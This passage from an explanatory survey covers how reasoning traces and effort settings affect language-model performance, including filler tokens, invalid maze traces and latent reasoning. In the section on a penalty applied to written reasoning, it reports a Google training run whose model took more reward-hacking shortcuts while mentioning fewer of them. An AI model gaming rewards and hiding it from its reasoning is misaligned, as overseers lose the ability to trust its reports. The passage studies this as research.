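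These results count against the simplest token view, that only the number of tokens matters. The same dots can help one model and not another, so their value depends on what the model has learned. Even for a strong model, filler seems to be a weak substitute for written steps. In the comparison by Ariel and colleagues, Qwen4-Max gained 16 points on competition mathematics from writing out steps. Claude gained only 6 points from the filler, though the tests differ.

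### Mazes with the wrong traces

Whereas dots have no content, the text that Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Semantics* has the form of a solution but belongs to another problem. They used the same kind of small maze model as Palod and colleagues' study of trace length. The model's traces list each cell that the A* search considers or finishes with, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal.

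Because A* has exact rules, a program can replay a trace and check every operation. The program rejects the whole trace for a single error, such as entering a wall, jumping to a cell that isn't adjacent, never reaching the goal or leading to a different path from the one in the answer.

The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and another on the same mazes with the traces swapped between them. In the second set, each maze still had its correct path, but the trace before it described a search through another maze. A third model learned only the paths. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that each model solved. The first column is for mazes of the type used in training, and the others are for mazes generated in different ways:

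| Trained on | Same type | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces and far better than the one trained without traces. In a second set of models, trained on mazes that were more open and had loops, the swapped-trace model scored 89.1% on mazes of the training type, against 56.2% for the correct-trace model.

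A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model is solving, so the benefit must come from something else. The extra tokens may let the model do more computation, as dots can. The model may also learn general facts about mazes from the traces, such as which cells are adjacent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces could do worse than those trained on only one kind.

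They then used GRPO to reward correct paths. The table shows the results on mazes of the training type. "Valid" is the percentage of correct answers that had a valid trace:

| Mazes and traces | Solved before | Solved after | Valid before | Valid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
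| Open, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

Reward improved accuracy in every case but did not reliably make the traces more valid. For the model trained on correct traces of open mazes, the share of all test mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' proof, which assumes that valid traces reach the right answer more often than invalid ones. On these mazes, invalid traces evidently reached the right answer often enough for the reward to make them more common.

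Valmeekam and colleagues stress that trace validity and correct answers are only loosely connected, but in the model trained on mazes without loops, about 97% of correct answers on familiar mazes had valid traces. The connection weakened on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training examples, 88% of correct answers had valid traces at familiar lengths, but only 52% did on the longest problems, where the model solved 16% of the mazes. The validity check is also strict enough that a trace may fail because of one error in an otherwise correct search.

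These small models can only solve mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a general language model, though its earlier training makes such results harder to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a question-answering experiment in which Llama and Qwen models trained on incorrect traces gave more correct answers than models trained on correct ones. In Gandhi and colleagues' work on Countdown, wrong solutions helped Llama as much as correct ones, but placeholder tokens did not help, so the form of the text still mattered.

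### Correct answers with invalid steps

The maze results don't hold for every task. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities depend on which. Kambhampati co-wrote both this study and the maze study.

In one problem, every salt marsh has 21 manatees, and every manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 of another. The question is how many organs a marsh has in total. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, so 18 + 21 = 16 and 21 × 16 = 14. A program checks that each step uses the right quantities and that the arithmetic is correct.

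The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. Some models learned from traces in which the opening sentences were scrambled into a single block of random word fragments, while the later sentences stayed intact. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of operations:

| Trained on | Up to 15 | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
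|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped traces | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No traces | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here the model trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than the model with no traces. On long problems it was hardly better than a program that always answers 0, which would be right about 15% of the time. The long problems are chains of calculations in which each result depends on earlier ones. A trace about another problem can't record those results, so it can act at most as filler. A network may be able to do more of the work in parallel when finding a path through a maze, but neither study tests this explanation.

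The scrambled traces helped even though the checking program rejected all of them, so text can be useful without being valid. Its content may still matter, because a scrambled block still contains the names and numbers from the problem, and readable steps follow it. Scrambling more of the sentences made the models progressively worse on long problems.

Even the model trained only on valid traces sometimes reached correct answers through invalid ones. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of these invalid traces at 23 operations were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. Typically, a step used the wrong quantity.

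Some of these answers are probably lucky. On problems with 23 operations, the model gave the right answer with a valid trace about 40% of the time and with an invalid trace 18% of the time. If nearly all its wrong answers also had invalid traces, about 30% of the invalid traces ended in the right answer, which is twice the accuracy of always answering 0. A step can also use the wrong quantity without changing the answer if that quantity happens to equal the right one. In the manatee problem, two quantities are 21.

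Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities a question requires, and took this as a sign that the models plan ahead. The study also showed that this behavior is at least partly a habit from the training data. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its traces avoided unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Even the original model made more unnecessary calculations when they kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity. Nearly all of those calculations were steps toward the quantity in the first question.

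### Which steps affect the answer

Nobody can automatically check every step a large model writes, but researchers can change or remove a step and see whether the answer changes. In a 2025 study, a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, did this with leading open models. Quanta Magazine reports that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

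This supports Mitchell's third point and fits the finding by Wang, McInerney and colleagues that accuracy often levels off well before a trace ends. But a step with little effect may still be meaningful. If a model solves a problem and then checks the result, removing the check won't change a correct answer. The figures also imply that 40–70% of the steps have more than a minimal effect, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole trace plays no part in producing the answer.

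A trace can also carry information unrelated to the meaning of its words. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty of five models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) at each token, and used how it changed over the trace to predict whether the final answer would be right. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces that led to right answers. At best, given one trace that led to a right answer and one that led to a wrong answer, the method ranked the right one higher about 81% of the time. It did almost as well using only the first 300 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, however, it was barely better than chance for two of the models.

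Grünefeld and colleagues put "reasoning" in quotation marks throughout because, they write, the field still has no definition of it. On GSM8K, their method worked about as well for ordinary Llama models as for a small model distilled from R1, so the connection between uncertainty and correctness doesn't distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

The critics' argument assumes that training puts no direct pressure on the content of the text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did put such pressure on the text, because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

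Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a model trained with a penalty on its reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solutions with signs of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the wording stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording.

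The 61% drop counts words, so it exaggerates how much less the model disclosed. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26% and the model mentioned 63.6% of them instead of 88.8%, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The model seems mostly to have learned to use fewer of the telltale words, and to some extent to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

This small run was not part of any production model, but it is evidence against both extremes in the dispute. At the start of training, the model mentioned nearly nine out of ten of its shortcuts, so its text was informative about what it was doing. By the end, the text was much less informative, although the model was taking at least as many shortcuts. What a model writes can therefore depend partly on how its developer scores the text.

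Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues also want developers to stop making traces look presentable, but their aim is to optimise the tokens purely for correct answers, even if the result no longer resembles language.

### Whether a definition can require reasoning steps

Some definitions mention reasoning. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe reasoning systems as trained to produce "explicit reasoning steps". Whether a model meets this condition depends on what counts as a reasoning step.

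If a reasoning model's steps must be valid, the maze model trained on swapped traces is not one, even though reward training brought it to 99.5% accuracy. The iGSM model trained on valid traces would qualify on familiar problems but only sometimes on harder ones. A model such as R1 writes many pages in ordinary language, so nobody could reliably check whether its steps are valid.

If the steps only have to look like reasoning, the swapped-trace model counts as a reasoning model, since its traces have the right form. But this condition tests only style, which a model can learn by imitation. It would also exclude a model that solved the same problems with an unreadable mixture of languages and symbols.

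A third option is to require only that the intermediate tokens improve the answer. This is the easiest condition to test, and R1, the swapped-trace model and Pfau's dot-writing models all meet it. The definition then doesn't need the word "steps", and it becomes the looser training view without the claim about content. Under this definition, a reasoning model is one that has learned, by reward or imitation, to write intermediate tokens that improve its answers.

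The strictest experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, each trained on a single kind of problem. They refute the claim that intermediate text must be valid to be useful, since a counterexample from a model of any size is enough, but they don't show that the traces of today's largest models are usually invalid. On long chains of calculation, even the small models needed intermediate text about the right problem.

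## Is the label a property of the weights or of a setting?

When DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model and its chat model were separate sets of weights, so it made little difference whether "reasoning model" meant the weights or how they behaved. Many developers now train one set of weights to do both jobs, and the same model may write thousands of intermediate tokens for one request and none for the next. When a user switches those tokens off, the model is still a reasoning model if the term means one that has learned to write useful intermediate tokens, but not if the term describes what a model does before a particular answer.

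### How Qwen3 learned to work both ways

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages. The first two produced a model that always writes a reasoning trace before answering. The first stage trained it to imitate long traces, and the second rewarded it for correct answers to 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check.

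The third stage, called thinking mode fusion, taught the model to answer without thinking as well. It learned by imitating two kinds of examples. Some had a full thinking block before the answer. The model had generated these itself, so that the extra training would not damage what it had already learned. Others had an empty block and covered tasks from mathematics to translation and role-playing. A short flag in the prompt indicated which kind of reply to give. Some examples with a full block had no flag, which made thinking the default. The fourth stage used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task and also rewarded the model for following the flag.

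Users can switch thinking off with the flag or by having the software insert the empty block. With the flag, the model has to write the empty block itself, and it sometimes fails. In a test with flags scattered through long conversations, it scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth. Having the software insert the block rules out this error.

The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter model scored with thinking on and off. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam, Arena-Hard consists of open-ended user requests, and LengthCtrl is Alibaba's own test of writing to a required length:

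| Benchmark | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| MATH-500 | 97.2 | 88.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| LengthCtrl | 73.5 | 87.3 |

With thinking off, the model performs like a good chat model of its time. It scores 31.0% on AIME, well above the 18.9% of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Alibaba's previous leading open chat model, which is more than twice its size. With thinking on, it solves over 80% of the same problems but is worse at writing to a required length.

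The two columns differ in more than whether thinking was on. Alibaba sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with thinking on and 0.7 with it off. With thinking off, it applied a strong presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the reply. This could hurt a long calculation that keeps using the same numbers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the usual prompt tells the model to return only the program. Alibaba removed this restriction only when thinking was on, so with thinking off the model was told not to write any working, which may account for part of the 34-point gap.

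Adding the switch also seems to have lowered the model's scores with thinking on. Before the third stage, it scored 83.8% on AIME and 68.4% on LiveCodeBench in that mode, slightly more than the finished model. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's ability to solve hard problems, and they accepted this in exchange for versatility.

A comparison in *S1Arena-MM* (2026) suggests that models learn to answer without thinking. The study tested models that take images and video as input. To get answers without thinking, it used either each model's normal "off" setting or the "on" setting with the thinking block ended before the model had written anything in it. The two methods produce the same prompt for the Qwen3.5 models, but slightly different prompts for Google's Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma and for Qwen3.8-27B, where the difference is one line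 that sets the reasoning effort. The models whose prompts differ were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the "on" prompt and an empty block than with the "off" prompt. Each model had the same weights and wrote no intermediate tokens either way, so the difference came from the prompt, probably because training had linked only the "off" prompt to immediate answers.

### How models learn effort levels

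Many models now offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of an on/off switch. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, a line in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation, sets the level. According to Raschka, the line reads "Reasoning effort:" followed by low, medium or high, and replies get longer and more accurate as the level rises. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained this behaviour.

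More is known about Inkling, an open-weight model from the company Thinking Machines, whose effort level is a number. During reinforcement learning, the developers put the number in the system message and changed the cost of each token to match. They have not published the formula, but Raschka suggests that the reward was roughly

reward = score for the answer − λ(*e*) × number of tokens,

where *e* is the effort level and λ(*e*) is the cost per token, which falls as *e* rises.

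Suppose a model solves a type of problem 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 90% of the time with 10,000. If a correct answer earns 1 point and training deducts 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, the short approach averages 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59 points and the long one 0.9 − 0.10 = 0.80, so training favours the long approach. If the deduction is 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens, the short approach averages 0.55 and the long one 0.40, so training favours the short approach. Because every prompt includes the effort number, the model can learn to write long replies at high numbers and short ones at low numbers. Without the number, it could learn only a compromise between the two.

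According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both models in the V4 family have three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning, using a different length penalty and maximum length for each mode. It then combined these and other specialists, more than ten in total, into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the combined model generates its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's next-token probabilities. Distillation replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. V4 therefore learned its modes from specialists that had received the rewards, which is another difficulty for a definition that requires a model's own weights to have been rewarded.

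Think Max also adds a paragraph to the system prompt. The paragraph begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to break the problem down, test its logic against difficult cases and write out every step and rejected idea. DeepSeek trained the model to respond to this paragraph, although it looks like an elaborate version of "Let's think step by step". Raschka argues that the paragraph would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model.

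He doesn't report a test of this, and it can't be entirely true of prompts in general, since a single sentence made GPT-3 write out its working in 2022. That sentence brought out behaviour the model already had, whereas V4's instruction selects a kind of reply that DeepSeek created in post-training. An instruction can also fail if training doesn't link it closely enough to behaviour. The s1 model, for example, largely failed to follow token limits even though its training prompts had included them. The setting is therefore a prompt, as the prompting view holds, but the training view correctly explains why it works.

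Developers differ in how strictly they enforce the effort levels. When Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on simple tasks with checkable answers, it gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for any response over the token budget. A correct answer that was too long therefore scored worse than a short wrong one. To train an effort setting for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA first had the model imitate traces that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had written at medium effort.

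As a result, level names can't be compared between models. "High" is the top level in gpt-oss and the middle one in Kimi K3, while OpenAI's newest models may have two levels above it. Even for one model, a name may not always mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists seven named levels for Inkling, from "none" to "max", but Thinking Machines' developer documentation page *thinking effort* warns that different interfaces may convert the names to different numbers. The numbers run from 0 to just under 1, and Thinking Machines' own software uses 0.9 by default.

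### Skipping the thinking block

Qwen3's developers trained it to answer after an empty thinking block. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma and colleagues tried the same method on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had learned to think by imitating DeepSeek's examples but had not been trained to answer after an empty block. To make it skip thinking, they began its reply with a thinking block containing only a sentence to the effect that it had finished thinking. They also replaced the prompt's instruction to reason step by step with one to answer without any thinking process.

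With no token limit, the model used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens when it skipped the thinking block. It was about as accurate as with thinking on two sets of formal proofs. On competition mathematics and programming, it was less accurate with one attempt but caught up when given many.

With a token limit, the model often did better when it skipped the thinking block. On the AMC 2023, a competition easier than AIME, it scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it at about 700 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, it did better with thinking when given a single attempt, but better without it when given two or more.

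The comparison at 700 tokens favours skipping the thinking. A program interrupted any thinking that reached the limit and forced a final answer, so the 28.9% mostly measures how well the model guesses from an unfinished trace. Ma and colleagues also set this limit slightly below the average length of the replies without thinking, so some of those replies could exceed the limit on replies with thinking. The extra length helps most on the hardest problems.

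The result seems less surprising once one reads what the model wrote. One AIME problem gives two equations with logarithms and asks for the product *xy*. With thinking, the model used 6,099 tokens. It found the answer, 25, fairly early, then spent most of the trace rechecking it and solving an equation numerically before writing out a tidy solution. Without thinking, it used 373 tokens, but it still worked through the problem before stating the answer. It applied the power rule for logarithms to both equations, used the fact that log*ₓ*(*y*) and log*ᵧ*(*x*) are reciprocals, and solved for *xy*.

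In this example, hardly any work moved from the thinking block to the visible answer, because the visible solution contained the main steps with or without thinking. Turning thinking off mainly removed the checking and the search for other methods. A programming example shows that this search isn't always useful. The task was to decide whether one swap could put the letters a, b and c in order. Without thinking, the model correctly explained that a swap works when exactly two letters are out of place. With thinking, it considered the same rule but rejected it after miscounting the misplaced letters in "cba". It then wrote a program that tried every swap, which was longer than the one written without thinking but also worked.

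Ma and colleagues give only a few such examples and don't measure how often replies without thinking contain useful steps. But if those replies used between a fifth and a half of the usual number of tokens, they had plenty of room for intermediate steps. Switching off "thinking" therefore often means only that the model doesn't write a separate block before its visible reply. Ariel and colleagues' "forced" answers left no room for steps, so they are a stricter test of answering without them.

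The experiment also partly supports the training view. The distilled model did much better than Qwen's chat model of the same size on AIME, programming and formal proofs, even when it skipped the block. Something it learned from DeepSeek's examples must therefore help even without a long trace. It might have learned to solve problems in fewer steps, or to write longer and more careful visible solutions. But the chat model nearly caught up on the AMC and a set of olympiad problems when both models had many attempts.

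### How developers and testers use the label

Yang and colleagues apply the label to a model's modes. They compare their largest Qwen3 model with R1 and o1 in a table of "reasoning" models, and compare the same weights with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in a table of "non-reasoning" models. The model scores 85.7% on the 2024 AIME in the first table and 40.1% in the second.

OpenAI's documentation uses the term for models, including GPT-5.5, even though users can set that model's reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI recommends this setting for tasks that don't benefit from any reasoning. Whether the term describes a model or a setting matters less for models that can't run without reasoning, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which also doesn't support "minimal". OpenAI also has a separate "pro" mode, which does more work at the same effort level, so the effort level alone doesn't determine how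 much computation a model uses.

Anthropic has separate settings for effort and thinking. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of what users pay for different settings, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort and adaptive thinking, in which the amount of thinking varies with the request. Users have to turn thinking off explicitly. In the study, requests that asked for high effort cost about one cent more per call on average than requests that left the setting out, although the two should be equivalent according to the documentation. The difference may be partly chance, since the amount a model writes varies between calls, but it is a reason to record exactly what a request contained.

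Google's models differ too, since its open Gemma 4 has a thinking switch and Gemini 3.1 Pro has none.

The label can determine how testers run a model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which sets the rules for a widely used ranking, has different default settings for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models run at temperature 0, where they always choose the most likely next token, and can write up to 16,384 tokens. Reasoning models run at temperature 0.6 and can write as much as the developer allows. If the developer recommends a different temperature, that overrides the default.

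These rules make practical sense, because a limit of 16,384 tokens would cut off many long traces. But they mean that a model with a switch may be tested with a different temperature and token limit as well as a different thinking mode, which is hard to reconcile with the stated principle that all models are tested under identical conditions. Karan and Du found that temperature alone can change a base model's score a great deal, though the effect on a finished chat model may be smaller.

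Artificial Analysis often gives a model's effort level along with its name. For example, it assigns 1,000 points to "GPT-5.5 (medium)" on one of its scales. This is more informative than calling GPT-5.5 a reasoning model, since it identifies what the testers ran.

Even "thinking on" can describe very different conditions. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests whether teams of models with unequal information can cooperate to deal with a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 runs with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking limited to 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. Removing the limit therefore added almost three times as many percentage points as turning on limited thinking. With limited thinking, fewer teams ran out of time, but more took a wrong action. The main results list this model with thinking off. With unlimited thinking, it would have beaten all but two of the other models there.

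Removing the limit on thinking doesn't always help. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models sometimes never stopped thinking, which gave scores close to zero. Alibaba doesn't publish a recommended limit for these models, so the report used 32,000 tokens, which it describes as arbitrary. The score of such a model therefore depends partly on the limit the tester chooses.

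### A kind of model, a mode or a point on a scale

If "reasoning model" names a kind of model, it describes the weights, which fits the training view. Qwen3 is a reasoning model at every setting, because training gave it the ability to use long traces whether or not a user wants them. The distilled model's good results with the thinking block skipped also suggest that such training changes more than the length of the trace. But the label can't explain why Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% on AIME at one setting and 31.0% at another, since it applies at both.

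If the term names a mode, it describes how someone ran the model. This reading fits the simple form of the token view. It also fits the prompting view, because a few words in the prompt can change the mode. It explains why Qwen3 belongs in both of Alibaba's tables. But the switch controls the thinking block, and a model can also show its working in the visible response. By the token view's standard, a model that writes 373 tokens of algebra before its answer is reasoning, even with thinking "off".

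Treating reasoning as a point on a scale fits the revised token view, which defines a reasoning model as one that makes good use of a variable amount of computation. Inkling's effort number comes closest to such a scale. But the number of tokens produced at a given effort setting depends on the model and the problem. More effort also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Wani and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.5's effort from "high" to "xhigh" added only 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. In some other cases, more effort lowered accuracy.

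These uses are compatible because people ask different questions. "Reasoning model" is a reasonable short answer to how a developer trained a model, which is a question about the weights. To explain a score, readers need to know how much the model wrote and under what settings. "Thinking on" or "thinking off" doesn't tell them enough, since "on" covers both 30.6% and 59.7% in the bomb test and "off" often includes written steps.

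A careful comparison should therefore name the exact model version and the thinking or effort setting, including any default that the tester left unchanged. It should also give the prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit and what happened to replies that reached the limit. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, much of this fits in a small table:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
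| Presence penalty | none stated | 1.5 |
| Token limit | 38,912 | 38,912 |
| Attempts averaged per problem | 64 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 31.0% |

The most useful addition would be the average number of tokens per reply, counted for the thinking block, the visible answer, and both together. The total shows how much computation each score required, and the separate counts show whether a model with thinking off could have worked through the problem in its answer. Measuring what written steps contribute also requires a condition in which the model has no room to write them.

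## Reasoning without written intermediate text

Some models do extra computation before they answer without writing any of it in a thinking block or the visible reply. Researchers call this latent reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) treats written and latent reasoning as two forms of one process, in which the model produces an intermediate result from the question and then bases its answer on the question and that result. The intermediate result is a sequence of tokens in written reasoning, whereas in latent reasoning it consists of numbers inside the network that never become text.

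### Feeding the internal state back in

A language model's forward pass ends with a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for the latest position in the text. Normally this list only helps determine the next token, and the next pass receives a different list of numbers, which represents the chosen token but not the alternatives.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skipped the choice of a token. Their method, Coconut (from "Chain of Continuous Thought"), works as follows:

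1. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode.
2. The network runs, and its final hidden state goes straight back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues call this a continuous thought.
3. After a fixed number of thoughts, another marker ends latent mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Each thought builds on the one before, so six thoughts add as many layers of computation in sequence as six written tokens would.

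The model has to learn to use these inputs. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on complete written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining text, so nothing specified what the thoughts should contain.

They tested the model on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about made-up categories. ProsQA, the harder set, requires finding a path through many statements, some of which lead to dead ends. The table gives accuracy in percent:

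| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Staged training, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, Coconut was twice as accurate as a model trained to answer directly, but much less accurate than one trained to write its steps. Pause tokens with the same training scored ten points lower than Coconut's continuous thoughts, so the benefit of the thoughts didn't come only from extra forward passes.

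On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than a model that wrote out its steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that a continuous thought can keep several paths open, while writing a step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, they had the model switch to words after one or two thoughts and measured the probability of each next category. After one thought, the most likely category was "lempus" (0.33). After two, it was "rorpus" (0.87), which is on a path that doesn't include "lempus".

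The search doesn't explain most of the gain, though the model may well search in this way. A model that went through the same staged training with nothing in place of the steps scored 95.5%, although it had no thoughts in which to search. On this task, the training schedule seems to matter much more than the thoughts. Coconut needed that schedule on all three tasks, and therefore needed written solutions to learn from.

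### Running the same layers again

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, add computation within a forward pass. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers (the prelude, P) convert the text *x* into an internal representation *e*. Four layers (the core, R) then run *r* times, and the last two (the coda, C) produce the probabilities for the next token:

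*e* = P(*x*)

*sᵢ* = R(*e*, *sᵢ*₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*

probabilities = C(*sᵣ*)

The starting state *s*₀ is random. The core receives *e* again in every loop, which keeps the process stable. With 32 loops, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Geiping and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token in about 800 billion tokens of text, much of it code and mathematics. They varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32, so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. They used no reward for correct answers and no special set of reasoning traces, though they mixed instruction data into the text. A model doesn't automatically learn to use its loops. In an earlier run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

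The researchers also trained an ordinary version, which ran the core only once, on 180 billion tokens. The table compares accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt and on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require recall:

| Model | Training tokens | Loops | GSM8K | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 180 billion | none | 2.2 | 73.2 |
| Recurrent | 180 billion | 1 | 0.2 | 54.1 |
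| Recurrent | 180 billion | 32 | 10.2 | 80.6 |
| Recurrent | 800 billion | 1 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| Recurrent | 800 billion | 32 | 42.1 | 93.5 |

The rise from 0% to 42.1% on GSM8K exaggerates the benefit of looping. With only one loop, the trained recurrent model is worse than the ordinary model even at recalling facts, so its 0% score is partly a result of stopping before its state is usable. The rise from 2.2% to 10.2% is a fairer comparison, although the recurrent model used far more computation in both training and answering.

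The 42.1% also depends on written steps, because the worked examples led the model to write out its solutions. Without the examples, the model scored 38.1% with 32 loops, and it may still have written some working. The result shows that loops can make each token more useful, but not that they can replace written steps. Geiping and colleagues present looping as compatible with longer written reasoning.

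The number of loops can also vary from token to token. When looping stopped as soon as another loop barely changed the predicted probabilities, the model used about 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The number of loops, like the length of a trace, is therefore not a simple measure of difficulty.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that continuous thoughts take up space in the model's context, as written tokens do, while loops leave the sequence the same length. The paper's recurrent model learns from the final output alone, with no target for the intermediate states.

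### Latent reasoning in larger models

By 2025, some latent methods had matched written steps on models as small as GPT-2. But *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that they fell behind above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap grew with model size. The paper's own method, LOTUS, places blocks of blank positions between the question and the answer, one for each expected step. The whole model runs over all the blocks several times. After the last loop, training pushes each position towards the corresponding token of a written solution, and a separate loss trains the model to give the correct answer a high probability. In use, the model answers directly from the hidden states, without needing to turn the blocks into text.

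On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored within one point of the same model trained to write its steps. On mathematics problems outside its training set, it did better on average than the step-writing version. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster than writing the steps as compact equations and 6.9 times faster than writing them as full sentences.

LOTUS still learned from a written solution to every training problem, and the model it matched had learned to imitate such solutions. Grade-school problems also need only a few steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hidden states could replace the thousands of tokens that R1 writes on a competition problem.

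Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, started instead with models that already wrote long traces. They first deleted parts of the traces of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model solved 92.8% of MATH-500 problems with complete traces and 90.6% with half of the tokens deleted at random, so its accuracy depended little on having the whole text.

They then added a small network that reads the main model's hidden states for the question and produces 256 vectors in a single pass. The main model, whose weights stay fixed, receives these vectors in place of a trace and writes its answer. They trained the small network first on correct answers and then with reinforcement learning using GRPO, which raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.3% to 48.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

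The same Qwen3 model scored 46.9% in non-thinking mode, so the vectors added only 1.5 points. The gain was 1.0 point for the 4-billion-parameter version, but results varied by benchmark. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 88.5% on GSM8K but fell from 44.8% to 39.3% on GPQA. The models could also write up to 1,024 tokens, so they could still work through problems in the visible answer. Jiang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include full-length traces, so they show an improvement over non-thinking mode but don't show that the vectors can replace thinking mode.

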